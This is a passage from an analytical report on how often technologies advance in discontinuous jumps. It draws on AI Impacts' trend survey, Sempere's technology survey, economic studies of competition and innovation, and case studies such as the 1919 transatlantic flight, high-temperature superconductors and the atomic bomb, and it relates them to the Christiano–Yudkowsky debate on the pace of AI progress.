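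Nobody can say which distribution applies to research in general. When a result is the sum of many small improvements, the distribution is probably close to normal, which is what Christiano expects of mature industries. When one idea may be worth more than all the others combined, as in Yudkowsky's examples, the distribution has a fat tail. The gaps between competing AI developers are some evidence of which distribution applies to AI, though they also reflect differences in budgets.

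The shape of the tail also depends on the metric. If results follow the Pareto distribution in the table, their logarithms follow an exponential one. Going from ten rivals to a hundred then triples the expected margin on an ordinary scale but leaves it unchanged on a logarithmic scale. When in doubt, AI Impacts prefers an exponential trend, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so AI Impacts' method would record a much smaller increase than a graph in ordinary units would suggest.

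### Competition and innovation in real industries

The best-known empirical study of competition and innovation is by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*. They used data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by the average profit margin in each industry, since firms with strong rivals cannot charge much more than their costs. They measured innovation by counting the companies' American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Innovation was highest where competition was moderate, and lower where it was very weak or very strong.

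Innovation can also affect profits, which would distort the result. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes, such as the Thatcher-era privatisations and the opening of the European single market, to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused, and the curve kept its shape.

One model of competition and innovation has two firms in each industry. When the firms are level, strong competition leaves both with little profit, so each has a reason to innovate to get ahead. If one firm is behind, strong competition reduces its reward for catching up, so it tries less. As competition rises, more industries end up with a laggard that has little reason to innovate, and average innovation eventually falls.

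Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, repeated the exercise with American manufacturing companies and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. He showed that a modified version of the model could fit both countries if firms within British industries were more evenly matched than those within American ones. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship*, reanalysed the British data and found a break in the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a specialised court for patent appeals. More competition went with more innovation before the break, but he found no relationship afterwards. This suggests that the original curve may come partly from combining two different periods, which is a serious problem for the finding.

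Economic models can produce almost any relationship between competition and innovation. Delbono and Lambertini (2017) simulated one familiar kind of research race and obtained a rising curve, a falling curve and an inverted U, depending on how strong the firms' different incentives were. Barbos derived the inverted U from a model in which firms choose both how much research to do and how risky it should be. A model that produces an inverted U is therefore weak evidence that real industries follow one.

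Even a reliable inverted U would be weak evidence about jumps. The British study measures how much patented innovation an industry produces in a year, and a hundred small patents could score the same as a few frequently cited ones. Its measure of competition is the profit margin on existing products, which does not exist in a field that has no products yet, and it does not separate the number of competitors from prior effort. The theoretical model assumes that every innovation is a step of the same size and that a laggard automatically copies the leader's previous technology, so no firm can ever be more than one step ahead.

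## What a survey of 38 historical trends found

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts tried to count historical cases to find out how often technologies actually jump, which the abstract arguments and economic models don't show. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from people responding to bounties or to questions on Facebook and Quora, and others from Google Images searches for graphs with abrupt steps. The researchers then looked for metrics with usable data, and set many cases aside when they found none. At the end of 2019, AI Impacts still had around fifty suggestions that it had not started on or had not finished.

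The completed work covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the firing rate of guns and deaths from syphilis. The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the trends, and 39 of these were at least a hundred years. One event can cause jumps in several trends, so the 88 jumps came from only 63 events. Most of the jumps were in trends so sparse or irregular that a point ten years ahead of the best guess was not very surprising, and only 20 were robust. Ten events produced the 14 jumps that were both large and robust.

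Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large and robust jump. The figure for technology in general is probably much lower, because the researchers picked trends that they expected to contain jumps. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. The bound is not strict because the researchers examined some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance each year of a large, robust jump, or roughly 1% per decade. These jumps still accounted for 14% of progress in the average trend.

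Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. But many suggested jumps turned out to be gradual, while the researchers came across others where they were not particularly looking.

### Jumps in features and in performance

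AI Impacts found far more jumps in some types of metric than in others. Of its results, this is the closest to the claim about neglect. The researchers separated metrics for usable products from technical metrics for basic physical quantities. They also separated features from performance proxies, which are closer to the purpose of the work.

| Type of metric | Example | Trends | Jumps per trend | Trends with a large jump |
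|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other types | Books produced per century | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

Features jumped more often than performance proxies, as the gradualist claim implies. But the difference is weaker evidence for that claim than the averages suggest, because at least 61 of the 88 jumps concern four subjects: the height of structures, the size of warships, the length of bridge spans and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts tracked the height of structures in four overlapping ways and found between five and eight jumps in each.

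AI Impacts found no large jumps among performance proxies, but this result depends on how it handled missing data. Cotton ginned per person per day is a performance proxy, so the count must leave out the doubtful thousand-year jumps of 1747 and 1788. Leaving them out is sensible, but the 73 jumps counted in product features include at least 53 that AI Impacts did not consider robust.

A rough calculation made for this report suggests that all six performance proxies would have had no large jumps about once in 160 times if chance alone had distributed the jumps among the 22 product features and performance proxies. If the cotton trend counts as having a large jump, a result this uneven would happen about once in 23 times. Both figures overstate the evidence, because the four measures of structure height are not independent. Grace also warned that outsiders may be better at noticing jumps in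 some kinds of metric, in which case the trends they suggested would differ even if the underlying rates of jumps did not.

A feature can also receive heavy investment. A navy, for example, can spend heavily on the size of its ships although size is not what the ships are for. AI Impacts did not measure spending or count researchers in any of its trends. Grace hoped someone would find out whether trends jump less when more effort goes more directly into maximising them.

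AI Impacts' study of the fastest passenger crossings of the Atlantic comes closest to measuring attention. From the 1840s shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the liner with the fastest crossing in regular service. In the records from 1841 to 1909, AI Impacts found only one jump, of ten years, by the *Oregon* in 1884. Aeroplanes held the record from 1919, and there were four jumps of 19 to 25 years between 1938 and 1974. By then the crossing time seems to have been less of a goal. A 1965 airliner set the subsonic record in 1979, and the captain's account suggests the attempt was unplanned.

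AI Impacts thinks this comparison weakly supports a link between jumps and neglect. The support is weak because people kept much better records of crossings when they cared about the speed title, and gaps in the records can make steady progress look abrupt. For example, the researchers found no records for the 15 years before Concorde's crossing in 1973. The comparison also concerns attention to one metric rather than effort across the whole field. Governments and companies were spending huge sums on faster aircraft in those decades, whether or not anyone was trying to break the Atlantic record.

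### The ten large and robust jumps

The table below describes the circumstances of the ten events that were both large and robust. The sizes are AI Impacts' figures, but the four columns to their right are this report's own judgements. A field can mean everyone trying to improve a metric or only those using the approach that succeeded, so the table gives a rating of prior effort for each. "Rivals" are independent groups using the successful method with serious resources. A "threshold" means that the new method could not affect the metric until it reached some minimum performance.

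| Event | Jump in years | Prior effort on the metric | Prior effort on the method | Rivals | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 | Low | Low | None known | No |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 | Moderate | Moderate | Many | No |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | High | Low | Few | Yes |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | High | Moderate | Few | Yes |
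| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | Low | High | Few | No |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | High | High | Many | Yes |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Over 100 | Moderate | High | Several | No |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | About 7,000 | Moderate | Low | Few | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | High | High | Few | Yes |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | 140 | Moderate | Low | Many | No |

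Six of the ten events had few or no competitors, and four had little prior effort on the method. Only the pyramid had little effort by both definitions. Five events involved a threshold, and four of these concerned crossing the Atlantic.

The transatlantic telegraph shows how a threshold works. Until 1858 the fastest message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. A cable that stopped halfway would have carried no messages between the two cities, so there was no slightly worse version to build first. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable between 1857 and 1866, supplying much of the money and raising the rest. The 1858 cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was an enormous jump for a short message, but a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

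These tallies cannot show that any of the columns predicts jumps, since every row is a jump. If six out of ten ordinary technologies also have few competitors, the six in the table are no evidence that having few competitors makes a jump more likely. Particle accelerators, for example, had few competitors and no jump. Anyone coding the table also knows that each technology jumped, which may lead them to remember a field as neglected. Another reader could reasonably change several of the ratings.

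The rating for the George Washington Bridge, for example, depends on what counts as a rival. Engineers had built long bridges for a century, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* lists eight jumps, four of them over a hundred years. But this bridge was a project of a single public body, the Port of New York Authority, and according to ASCE's *George Washington Bridge* its 3,500-foot span was nearly twice as long as its largest predecessor's. Grace did not know why it was so long. She noted that it connected New York with New Jersey, where a crossing was unusually valuable, and that its designer used a new theory that allowed a much thinner deck.

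The altitude record set by the Paris Gun, a German weapon that shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, probably had more to do with demand than with technology. The gun's shells rose to 42 kilometres. Grace gives the previous record as around one mile, but AI Impacts' own table lists a balloon at 7,280 metres in 1803, so the gun reached about six times the earlier height, not 25 times. She suggests that shooting so high had been possible for some time but nobody had thought it worthwhile. The gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and the Germans wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. This fits Christiano's view that big jumps occur where the results matter little.

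### The transatlantic flight of 1919

In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. They had several well-equipped competitors for a large prize, which the *Daily Mail* had offered before the First World War and suspended during the fighting. After the war, four teams, including theirs, took aircraft to Newfoundland. Two of the others set out on 18 May, but one crashed on take-off under the weight of its fuel and the other came down in the sea after an engine failure. The fourth team was still testing its aircraft when Alcock and Brown left. If Alcock and Brown had failed, somebody else might well have succeeded soon afterwards.

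Neither low effort nor a lack of rivals can explain this jump. Grace's explanation is that an aeroplane's speed made no difference to the Atlantic record until it could fly the whole distance. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, so crossing the ocean at that speed would have put it only about six years ahead of trend. But the first aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing was at least 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster for 16 years before one made the crossing, so the record reflected all of that progress at once.

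Rivals can still reduce such a jump by reaching the threshold sooner, when the new method is less developed. If the earlier trend was a straight line, an aeroplane crossing at 52 knots, about twice the liners' speed, would have produced a jump roughly a third as large, though still equal to about a century of progress at the earlier rate. The war may have made the jump larger, because it suspended the contest while governments paid for better bombers.

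The jump was also much smaller for travellers. Alcock and Brown flew a bomber adapted for range, not for passengers, and travellers kept crossing by ship. A metric such as the cost of a comfortable crossing would probably show no jump in 1919. Christiano's reply about the Wright brothers, that flight was not yet important, therefore applies here too, but only for a metric that includes cost and comfort. Speed alone still made a very large jump, even though several capable teams were competing.

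The jump was easier to predict than its size suggests. Someone who plotted the range and speed of aeroplanes separately could have estimated when they would first cross the ocean and how fast. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. A forecaster who looked only at the record for Atlantic crossings and knew that many people were competing to break it would have expected another small gain.

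### The superconductor race of 1987

The record temperature for superconductivity rose by only 0.41 degrees a year until 1986. An accepted theory from 1957 seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. When the IBM physicists reported a copper oxide that superconducted at 35 kelvin, they showed that the supposed limit was wrong. The record reached 93 kelvin the next year with YBa2Cu3O7, a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. The figures in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) give the size of the second jump:

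(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140

Many competing laboratories were working on the new materials by the time of the larger jump. The smaller jump, in 1986, came before this competition, but Grace did not consider it robust because the earlier trend was uneven. As in the simple patent races, competition slightly increased the size of the larger jump by making it happen sooner. If a single laboratory had taken ten years instead of one to find the yttrium compound, the jump would have been about 131 years.

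Little prior effort fits this case much better than few competitors. The copper oxides had received about a year of serious work, so most of their easy improvements were still available. Adding more physicists to the older search might not have helped much, since they would have learned the same theory that discouraged looking above 30 kelvin. Competitors also used up the opportunity quickly here. Another compound reached 105 kelvin later in 1987, only ten years ahead of the revised trend, and the record passed 130 kelvin by 1993.

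Progress after 1986 averaged 5.7 degrees a year. At that rate, the rise from 35 to 93 kelvin was about ten years' progress in one year. That is a jump of nine years, which AI Impacts would not record. Nobody could have used this rate in 1987, since it includes the jump, but it shows why Grace sees the discovery more as the start of a faster trend than as an isolated jump. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. Grace described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it is right, a jump is often a sign of more fast progress to come. One possible reason is that a surprising result attracts money and people, as the first copper oxide did.

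### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, one of the most famous engineers in Victorian Britain, designed the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists it at 18,915 gross tons, against 3,270 for the *Great Britain*, which entered service 15 years earlier. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. As far as Grace could tell, the ship was built because Brunel thought it would be a good idea. He meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but that route never had enough traffic. It ran on the Atlantic instead, where it was slower than other liners, and it lost money until its owners sold it in 1864. Two years later it laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

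AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) explains that the estimate of about 400 years relies on the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships because there is no long data series for ships in general. In *Discontinuous Progress*, independent researcher Nuño Sempere compared the *Great Eastern* with passenger and sailing ships and put the jump at about 40 years. Every estimate, including one from a hyperbolic curve, exceeds ten years, but only the 400-year estimate makes this a large jump.

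Any of Brunel's rivals with enough money could have attempted a very big ship, but they saw no use for one, and the *Great Eastern*'s losses suggest that they were right. Competition therefore did not prevent the jump, which took only one determined engineer and investors who believed him, but it may explain why nobody followed him. This is consistent with Grace's falling-cost model, which limits jumps in value for money but not in performance.

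### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

Sempere also did a separate survey of 50 technologies, which he took from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology to avoid selecting for jumps. He reasoned that the list's editors had not been thinking about jumps when they wrote it. After reading about each technology, he judged that 19 had a jump in their history, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the jumps "big", including aviation, printing, radar, aluminium production and nuclear weapons.

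Sempere's 12 big jumps out of 50 technologies come to 24%. Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' rules, which gives 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure of 32%. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that both projects had covered eight of the same technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three. If that proportion held for all 12, the share would be about 10%. The samples are small, but they suggest that AI Impacts' method of choosing cases roughly tripled the apparent frequency of jumps.

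Sempere made his judgements quickly and did not measure jumps in years. He acknowledged that his interest in the subject might lead him to see too many jumps. One critic, who expected AI to advance gradually, went through the 12 big jumps and disputed several. Sempere had listed the MOSFET, the type of transistor that later enabled integrated circuits, as a possible jump. The critic pointed out that it was at first slower and less reliable than existing transistors. Another reader added that the cost of computation had fallen at much the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

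The critic agreed that printing had jumped and attributed this to how little work had gone into improving the copying process. He presumed that this work was far less than the roughly 25,000 person-years spent copying manuscripts each year when the press appeared. He thought that people had also put little effort into producing cars quickly before the industry became viable. His explanation may be correct, but he gave it after learning that these technologies had jumped, and he admitted that he knew very little about most of the areas. He offered no similar estimates for the 18 technologies without jumps, so his comments don't test whether low effort predicts jumps.

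Radar raises a different problem. It improved extremely fast in the Second World War, when several governments paid for large parallel programmes. Sempere counted this as a big jump, while the critic thought it consistent with gradual progress because more effort had produced more results. Both can be right about the facts. But if jumps caused by a sudden rise in spending do not count, no evidence could ever show that a sudden concentration of spending causes jumps. A forecaster who did not expect the extra money would have been just as surprised by how fast radar improved.

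Sempere split his list into broad fields, such as robotics, and narrower ones, which allows a crude comparison related to effort. Broad fields contain more separate technologies and so have more chances to jump, but he pointed out that they may also attract more money and talent, which could make large gains harder. Big jumps were equally common in both groups, at 24%. This is weak evidence about the effect of effort, because the two factors may have cancelled out and he decided which fields were broad partly by intuition.

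### How to measure effort directly

A proper test would choose trends without regard to whether they had jumps, then record how much people were spending or how many were working on each. Sempere's list is a reasonable place to start. The researchers would have to choose the metrics and define the boundaries of each field before looking at how it progressed.

For each trend and decade, researchers would measure prior effort by total spending or headcount, competition by the number of independent groups with serious resources, and concentration by the largest group's share of all effort. These measures would differ enough between fields to show which one matters. They would also need to note whether the new method had a threshold to cross. Otherwise, they might attribute a jump like the one in the telegraph to a lack of competitors, when it would have happened with any number of rival cables.

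A test of the neglect claim could rule out hindsight by using only the spending figures for one decade to predict jumps in the next. *description vs simulated prediction*, a post connected with AI Impacts' work, takes the same approach to trends. It examines how often people in the past would have been wrong if they had predicted that the trends of their time would continue, and how often they would have seen hints of a coming break.

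The same gain counts as a larger jump in a slow trend than in a fast one. To account for this, researchers could compare only trends that had been improving at similar rates, or measure each gain against the usual size of steps in its trend as well as in years of progress at the trend's past rate.

Such a study would also have to be much bigger than either survey, including AI Impacts' survey of 38 trends. By this report's own calculation, if 12% of neglected trends and 4% of well-funded ones contain a large, robust jump, a study would need about 360 trends, 180 of each kind, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Figures on research spending are scarce before the twentieth century, so the study would have to use rougher substitutes, such as counts of patents or workshops, or leave out many of the oldest cases, including the pyramid and the cotton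 gins.

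## The atomic bomb as a test of the claim

The atomic bomb is by far the largest jump in AI Impacts' survey. A kilogram of gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, releases about as much energy as half a kilogram of TNT, so its relative effectiveness is 0.5. By the early 1940s, after more than eleven centuries, chemists had raised that figure to about 2. The plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945 reached about 4,500.

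Before the atomic bomb, the relative effectiveness of explosives doubled about every 570 years. The bomb was about 2,250 times as effective as the best chemical explosive, a gain of a little over eleven doublings, or 6,400 years of progress at that pace. These figures are rounded, and AI Impacts gets about seven thousand years from its own data. A straight-line trend and an exponential trend that leaves out early gunpowder each gave AI Impacts more than three thousand years. The comparison understates the gap because it uses the weight of the whole bomb but only the weight of the explosive material in conventional weapons. Counting only the plutonium, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that it was about three million times as explosive as TNT.

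### Prior effort

Armies had cared about explosives for centuries. According to Ord, the United States spent $2.8 billion on bombs, mines and grenades in the Second World War. Most of that money paid for more explosives rather than better ones, but explosives as a whole were not a neglected field.

Nobody had worked on nuclear explosives, because nobody knew about fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus and releases some of its energy. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered it in December 1938. Physicists had been causing fission without realising it since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought it had made new, heavier elements, for which Fermi won a Nobel Prize. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and few people took notice.

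The obstacle was a mistake that many able people shared, not a lack of interest. A bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions. By Ord's account, only two physicists, Leo Szilard and Lev Landau, had thought of a chain reaction in the six years before 1939. After Hahn corrected the mistake and news of fission spread, three others had the idea independently within about a week.

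With more physicists, fission might have been discovered a few years sooner, but just as abruptly. Prior effort was therefore low only if the field is defined as nuclear explosives. Effort in that field was low before 1939 because fission had not been discovered, and more investment in weapons would not have changed that.

Governments had an opportunity to invest in fission research between 1939 and 1941 but spent little on it. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that the American government spent around $15 million in those years.

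### Competitors

Wellerstein writes that by early 1940 scientists in France, Germany, Britain and the United States had asked their governments to support research on military uses of fission, and that Japanese and Soviet scientists did the same over the next two years. Ord says that all five major powers in the war tried to develop a bomb. Japan's programme grew to about 100 researchers, and the Soviet one had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. If only actors with serious resources count, the United States had almost no competitors by 1943.

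The smaller programmes made different mistakes. British and German scientists measured the properties of graphite wrongly, so they rejected it as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons inside a reactor. Soviet scientists considered only reactors with uranium and moderator evenly mixed, which need enriched uranium, so they wrongly thought they had to enrich uranium before they could build any reactor. The American programme was no better at first. For two years its scientists did not realise that a uranium bomb must use fast neutrons, until the British told them. Having several groups helped to correct errors, particularly once Britain and the United States shared results, but none of the groups built a weaker bomb first.

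Accounts differ on why Germany, the rival the Americans feared most, did not build a bomb. Ord emphasises that Nazi policy had driven out many of the best physicists, and he cites evidence that the Germans never considered a fast-neutron bomb. According to Wellerstein, German officials reviewed the idea in early 1942 and judged it feasible, but decided against a major effort because it would be costly, risky and slow, and they expected to win the war soon. A lack of money alone did not prevent a German bomb, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the atomic project.

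If Wellerstein is right, the field had few serious competitors partly because governments considered entering and declined. Ord explains their reluctance by comparing the decision to an auction in which even the losers pay. Governments did not know whether the bomb would take years or decades, and one that spent too little would get nothing. Fear of a rival also raised spending. American leaders approved the full project partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be ahead.

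As in the simple patent races, more serious competitors would probably have brought the date forward without making the first bomb less powerful.

### Concentrated spending

American spending rose very suddenly. By Wellerstein's figures, the army spent an average of $2.5 million a day in 1944, so every six days it spent as much as the government had spent on fission research from 1939 to 1941. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total through the end of 1945 at $1,889,604,000 in the dollars of the time. About 84% of this went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and the separate research and development budget together received less than 8%.

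How concentrated the spending was also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Nearly all the world's spending on nuclear explosives was American. Among explosives generally, the project was large but not dominant, since the United States spent about one and a half times as much on bombs, mines and grenades. Ord calculates that the project cost as much as nine days of the American war effort.

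The increase might easily not have happened. Senior American science administrators had doubted that a bomb was worth the scientists and money it would need. A British committee sent them a report with more optimistic calculations, but the head of the American programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded several influential Americans to act. President Roosevelt then approved the project, apparently consulting only his chief science administrator, Vannevar Bush. Wellerstein calls the wartime bomb an "unexpected and improbable outcome", and thinks a more bureaucratic process might have delayed or prevented it.

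The money mainly made the bomb arrive sooner. The project pursued uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel and tried several ways of enriching uranium at once. If the United States had kept spending about $5 million a year, as it did from 1939 to 1941, it would have needed about 380 years to spend $1.89 billion. Even then, the first bomb would have been more than six thousand years ahead of the trend in explosives. The delay would actually have been much shorter, because cheaper methods appeared. Small teams got centrifuges working after the war, and Ord estimates that they are about 50 times as efficient as the other ways of enriching uranium.

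The spending may also have been a result of the coming jump. AI Impacts suggests that governments have little reason to spend small sums each year on something that yields nothing until they have spent a very large sum. If so, a forecaster who knew about the project in 1943 would have been right to treat the spending as a warning, even though it did not determine how powerful the bomb would be.

### Energy, critical mass, discovery and money

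The simplest explanation for the size of the jump is the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, while uranium fission can release about 80 million. In the table that AI Impacts uses, the best chemical fuel, compressed hydrogen, stores 142 megajoules per kilogram and the weakest nuclear source releases more than 580,000, so an inventor moving from chemical to nuclear reactions had no intermediate source to try.

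An energy gap doesn't guarantee a jump, because the first version of a technology may use its energy source very badly. The first jet cars to beat ordinary cars were only a little faster, although jet engines were capable of much higher speeds. Per kilogram of its total weight, the Nagasaki bomb released only roughly one four-thousandth of the energy available from fission, but that was still more than two thousand times as much as chemical explosives release.

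Nobody began with a much weaker bomb because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, called the critical mass. With less, too many neutrons escape and there is no nuclear explosion. One reader of AI Impacts objected, correctly, that very weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made with impure plutonium can "fizzle", blowing itself apart before much of the material has split, and release less energy than a thousand tons of TNT. But if a bomb as heavy as the one used at Nagasaki had fizzled with a yield of 500 tons, its relative effectiveness would have been about 107, still some 3,300 years ahead of trend. It would have matched chemical explosives only if its yield had been as low as about nine tons.

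Scientists also did not know where the threshold was. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated a critical mass of 44 tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, or 13 tons if a reflector returned escaping neutrons. Less than a year later, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain estimated it at a pound or two. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than twice what its design required. The British report of 1941 estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, and Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Rival governments therefore could not tell when they could afford to cross the threshold.

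The table compares four explanations. Its last column is a judgement about what would probably have happened, which nobody can check directly.

| Explanation | What it best explains | The first bomb without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between chemical and nuclear energy | Size of the jump | Little better than TNT |
| Critical mass | Lack of feeble early versions and high minimum cost | Possibly a series of weaker bombs |
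| Late discovery of fission | Why nobody had tried before 1939 | Earlier, and about as powerful |
| Concentrated spending | Why the bomb was ready by 1945 | Later, and about as powerful |

All four were present in 1945, so we cannot tell from the bomb alone how often any of them leads to a jump. Ord calls the national programmes something of a natural experiment. They differed in money, scientists and leadership, which helps explain why only one built a bomb during the war. But they all faced the same laws of physics and learned of fission at about the same time, so comparing them cannot show why the bomb was so powerful. The argument that its power came from the energy gap relies on physics instead.

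Nuclear reactors use the same energy source as the bomb and also need a critical mass, but in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* Christiano writes that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major discontinuity. He thinks war is unusually sensitive to how much energy a weapon holds per unit of weight. AI Impacts similarly expects that nuclear fuel may one day cause a dramatic jump in the density of stored energy, though arguably not in its cost. The energy gap therefore seems to cause jumps mainly in metrics where weight matters.

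### What an early bomb was worth

Christiano thought the case for a sudden jump was much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, because of the energy gap and because nobody could make a cheaper bomb by making it weaker or less reliable. He concluded that the gradualist view does not make a strong prediction about the bomb. This exception is reasonable because it depends on physical facts that scientists knew before anyone built a bomb. But it also means gradualists can't count the bomb's ordinary cost per unit of energy as a success for their view.

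*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* says that during the war, and probably for several years afterwards, nuclear weapons cost about as much to make as conventional explosives with the same energy. It uses AI Impacts' figures, which in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent are about $16,800 for each additional early plutonium bomb, $10,500 for TNT and $5,600 for ammonium nitrate. Spreading the development cost over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000.

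The figure of $16,800 depends on an anecdote. Shortly before take-off for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot what the bomb had cost, and he answered about $25 million. Ord calculates from the project's accounts that a uranium bomb cost about $97 million to produce, excluding plant construction. Because the uranium bomb also had a smaller explosion, it cost nearly ten times as much as TNT for the same explosive energy, so the rough equality in cost holds at best for plutonium bombs.

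Christiano also compared the bomb with firebombing. He took from a thesis an estimate that firebombing cost about £5,000 for each person killed, which he tentatively converted to $10,000. If an atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people, killing as many by firebombing would have cost about $1 billion. Dividing the project's cost between the two bombs dropped on Japan gives about $945 million each, so the two methods cost about the same. If the thesis used wartime pounds, which were worth four dollars, the atomic bomb cost about half as much as firebombing.

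Christiano thought that by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred bombs, atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing, measured by cost per death rather than per unit of explosive energy. That is a rapid gain. He notes that the economy was doubling about every twenty years, and at that rate a tenfold improvement would take about 66 years. The tenfold estimate assumes that each of a hundred bombs would have reached a crowded city.

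He also guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a decisive strategic advantage, while a two-year lead probably would not. The United States led by about four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949.

Commenters raised several objections:

- American bombers of the late 1940s were slow, and Soviet jet fighters might have shot most of them down.
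- The United States had fewer than a hundred bombs in 1948. One commenter, citing the writer Eric Schlosser, put the number at barely a dozen, most of them unusable.
- American planners did not know how long their lead would last, and some expected the Soviet Union to need another 10 to 20 years.
- Four years of progress in fighters, tanks or codebreaking would also have decided the Second World War, so the bomb was less exceptional than Christiano thought.

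Another commenter replied that the stockpile was small because the United States had chosen not to exploit its advantage. Ord's production figures support this. Shortly after the war, officials estimated that the country could make 16 to 18 bombs a year, which would have given it about 50 by August 1948. But the commenter did not answer the objection about bombers, and it is unclear whether 50 bombs would have been enough. Explosives jumped thousands of years ahead of trend in a single test, but military dominance required many bombs and aircraft that could deliver them, and both took years to build.

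### The bomb as an outer limit

The bomb came up again when Christiano and colleagues talked with Yudkowsky in September 2021. Christiano said that he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars and almost everything else, while Yudkowsky seemed to expect it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano called the bomb "the outer limit of what looks plausible", a case in which someone could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. He asked Yudkowsky to name another technology with such an abrupt effect.

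Yudkowsky offered the Wright Flyer as an example, and asked whether Christiano would also dismiss the atomic bomb. He said the bomb had arguably not changed the outcome of the war, and that Japan surrendered partly because it wrongly believed the United States could drop one every week. He thought someone could surely draw a graph that made nuclear weapons look ordinary, particularly if it measured destruction against the whole industry's spending.

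Christiano considered the atomic bomb more abrupt than almost any other technology, though less abrupt than Yudkowsky expected AI to be. The project had taken years and tens of billions in today's money, and he estimated that it needed a few more years and tens of billions more before it greatly improved destruction or deterrence per dollar. He also thought it was no coincidence that the country that built the bomb was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons and had put a large fraction of its weapons resources into the project.

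Christiano corrected himself almost at once, saying that the United States had accounted for only about 35% of world spending on munitions, and the project for a couple of per cent of total munitions spending. These were offhand figures, but Ord's comparison makes the second believable if Christiano meant American munitions. The project cost about 0.6% of everything the United States spent on the war, and munitions were only part of that.

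The correction considerably weakens Christiano's point about concentration. His first figures implied that the bomb needed an actor so dominant that no rival could have afforded the same attempt. In fact, the United States was the largest of several large spenders, and it made the bomb with a small share of its weapons budget. Its wealth helps to explain why it could pay for every promising method at once, and so why it finished first. But other governments made no serious attempt more because they doubted that a bomb was possible in time, and because the war was being fought on some of their territory, than because they lacked the money.

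## Other crash programmes of the Second World War and the Cold War

The Manhattan Project was one of several crash programmes, in which a state multiplies its spending on one technical goal within a few years. If suddenly concentrating spending tends to cause jumps, the other programmes should have caused them too. Most of them isolate the effect of spending better than the atomic bomb does, because they had no advantage like that of nuclear over chemical energy.

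### The V-2

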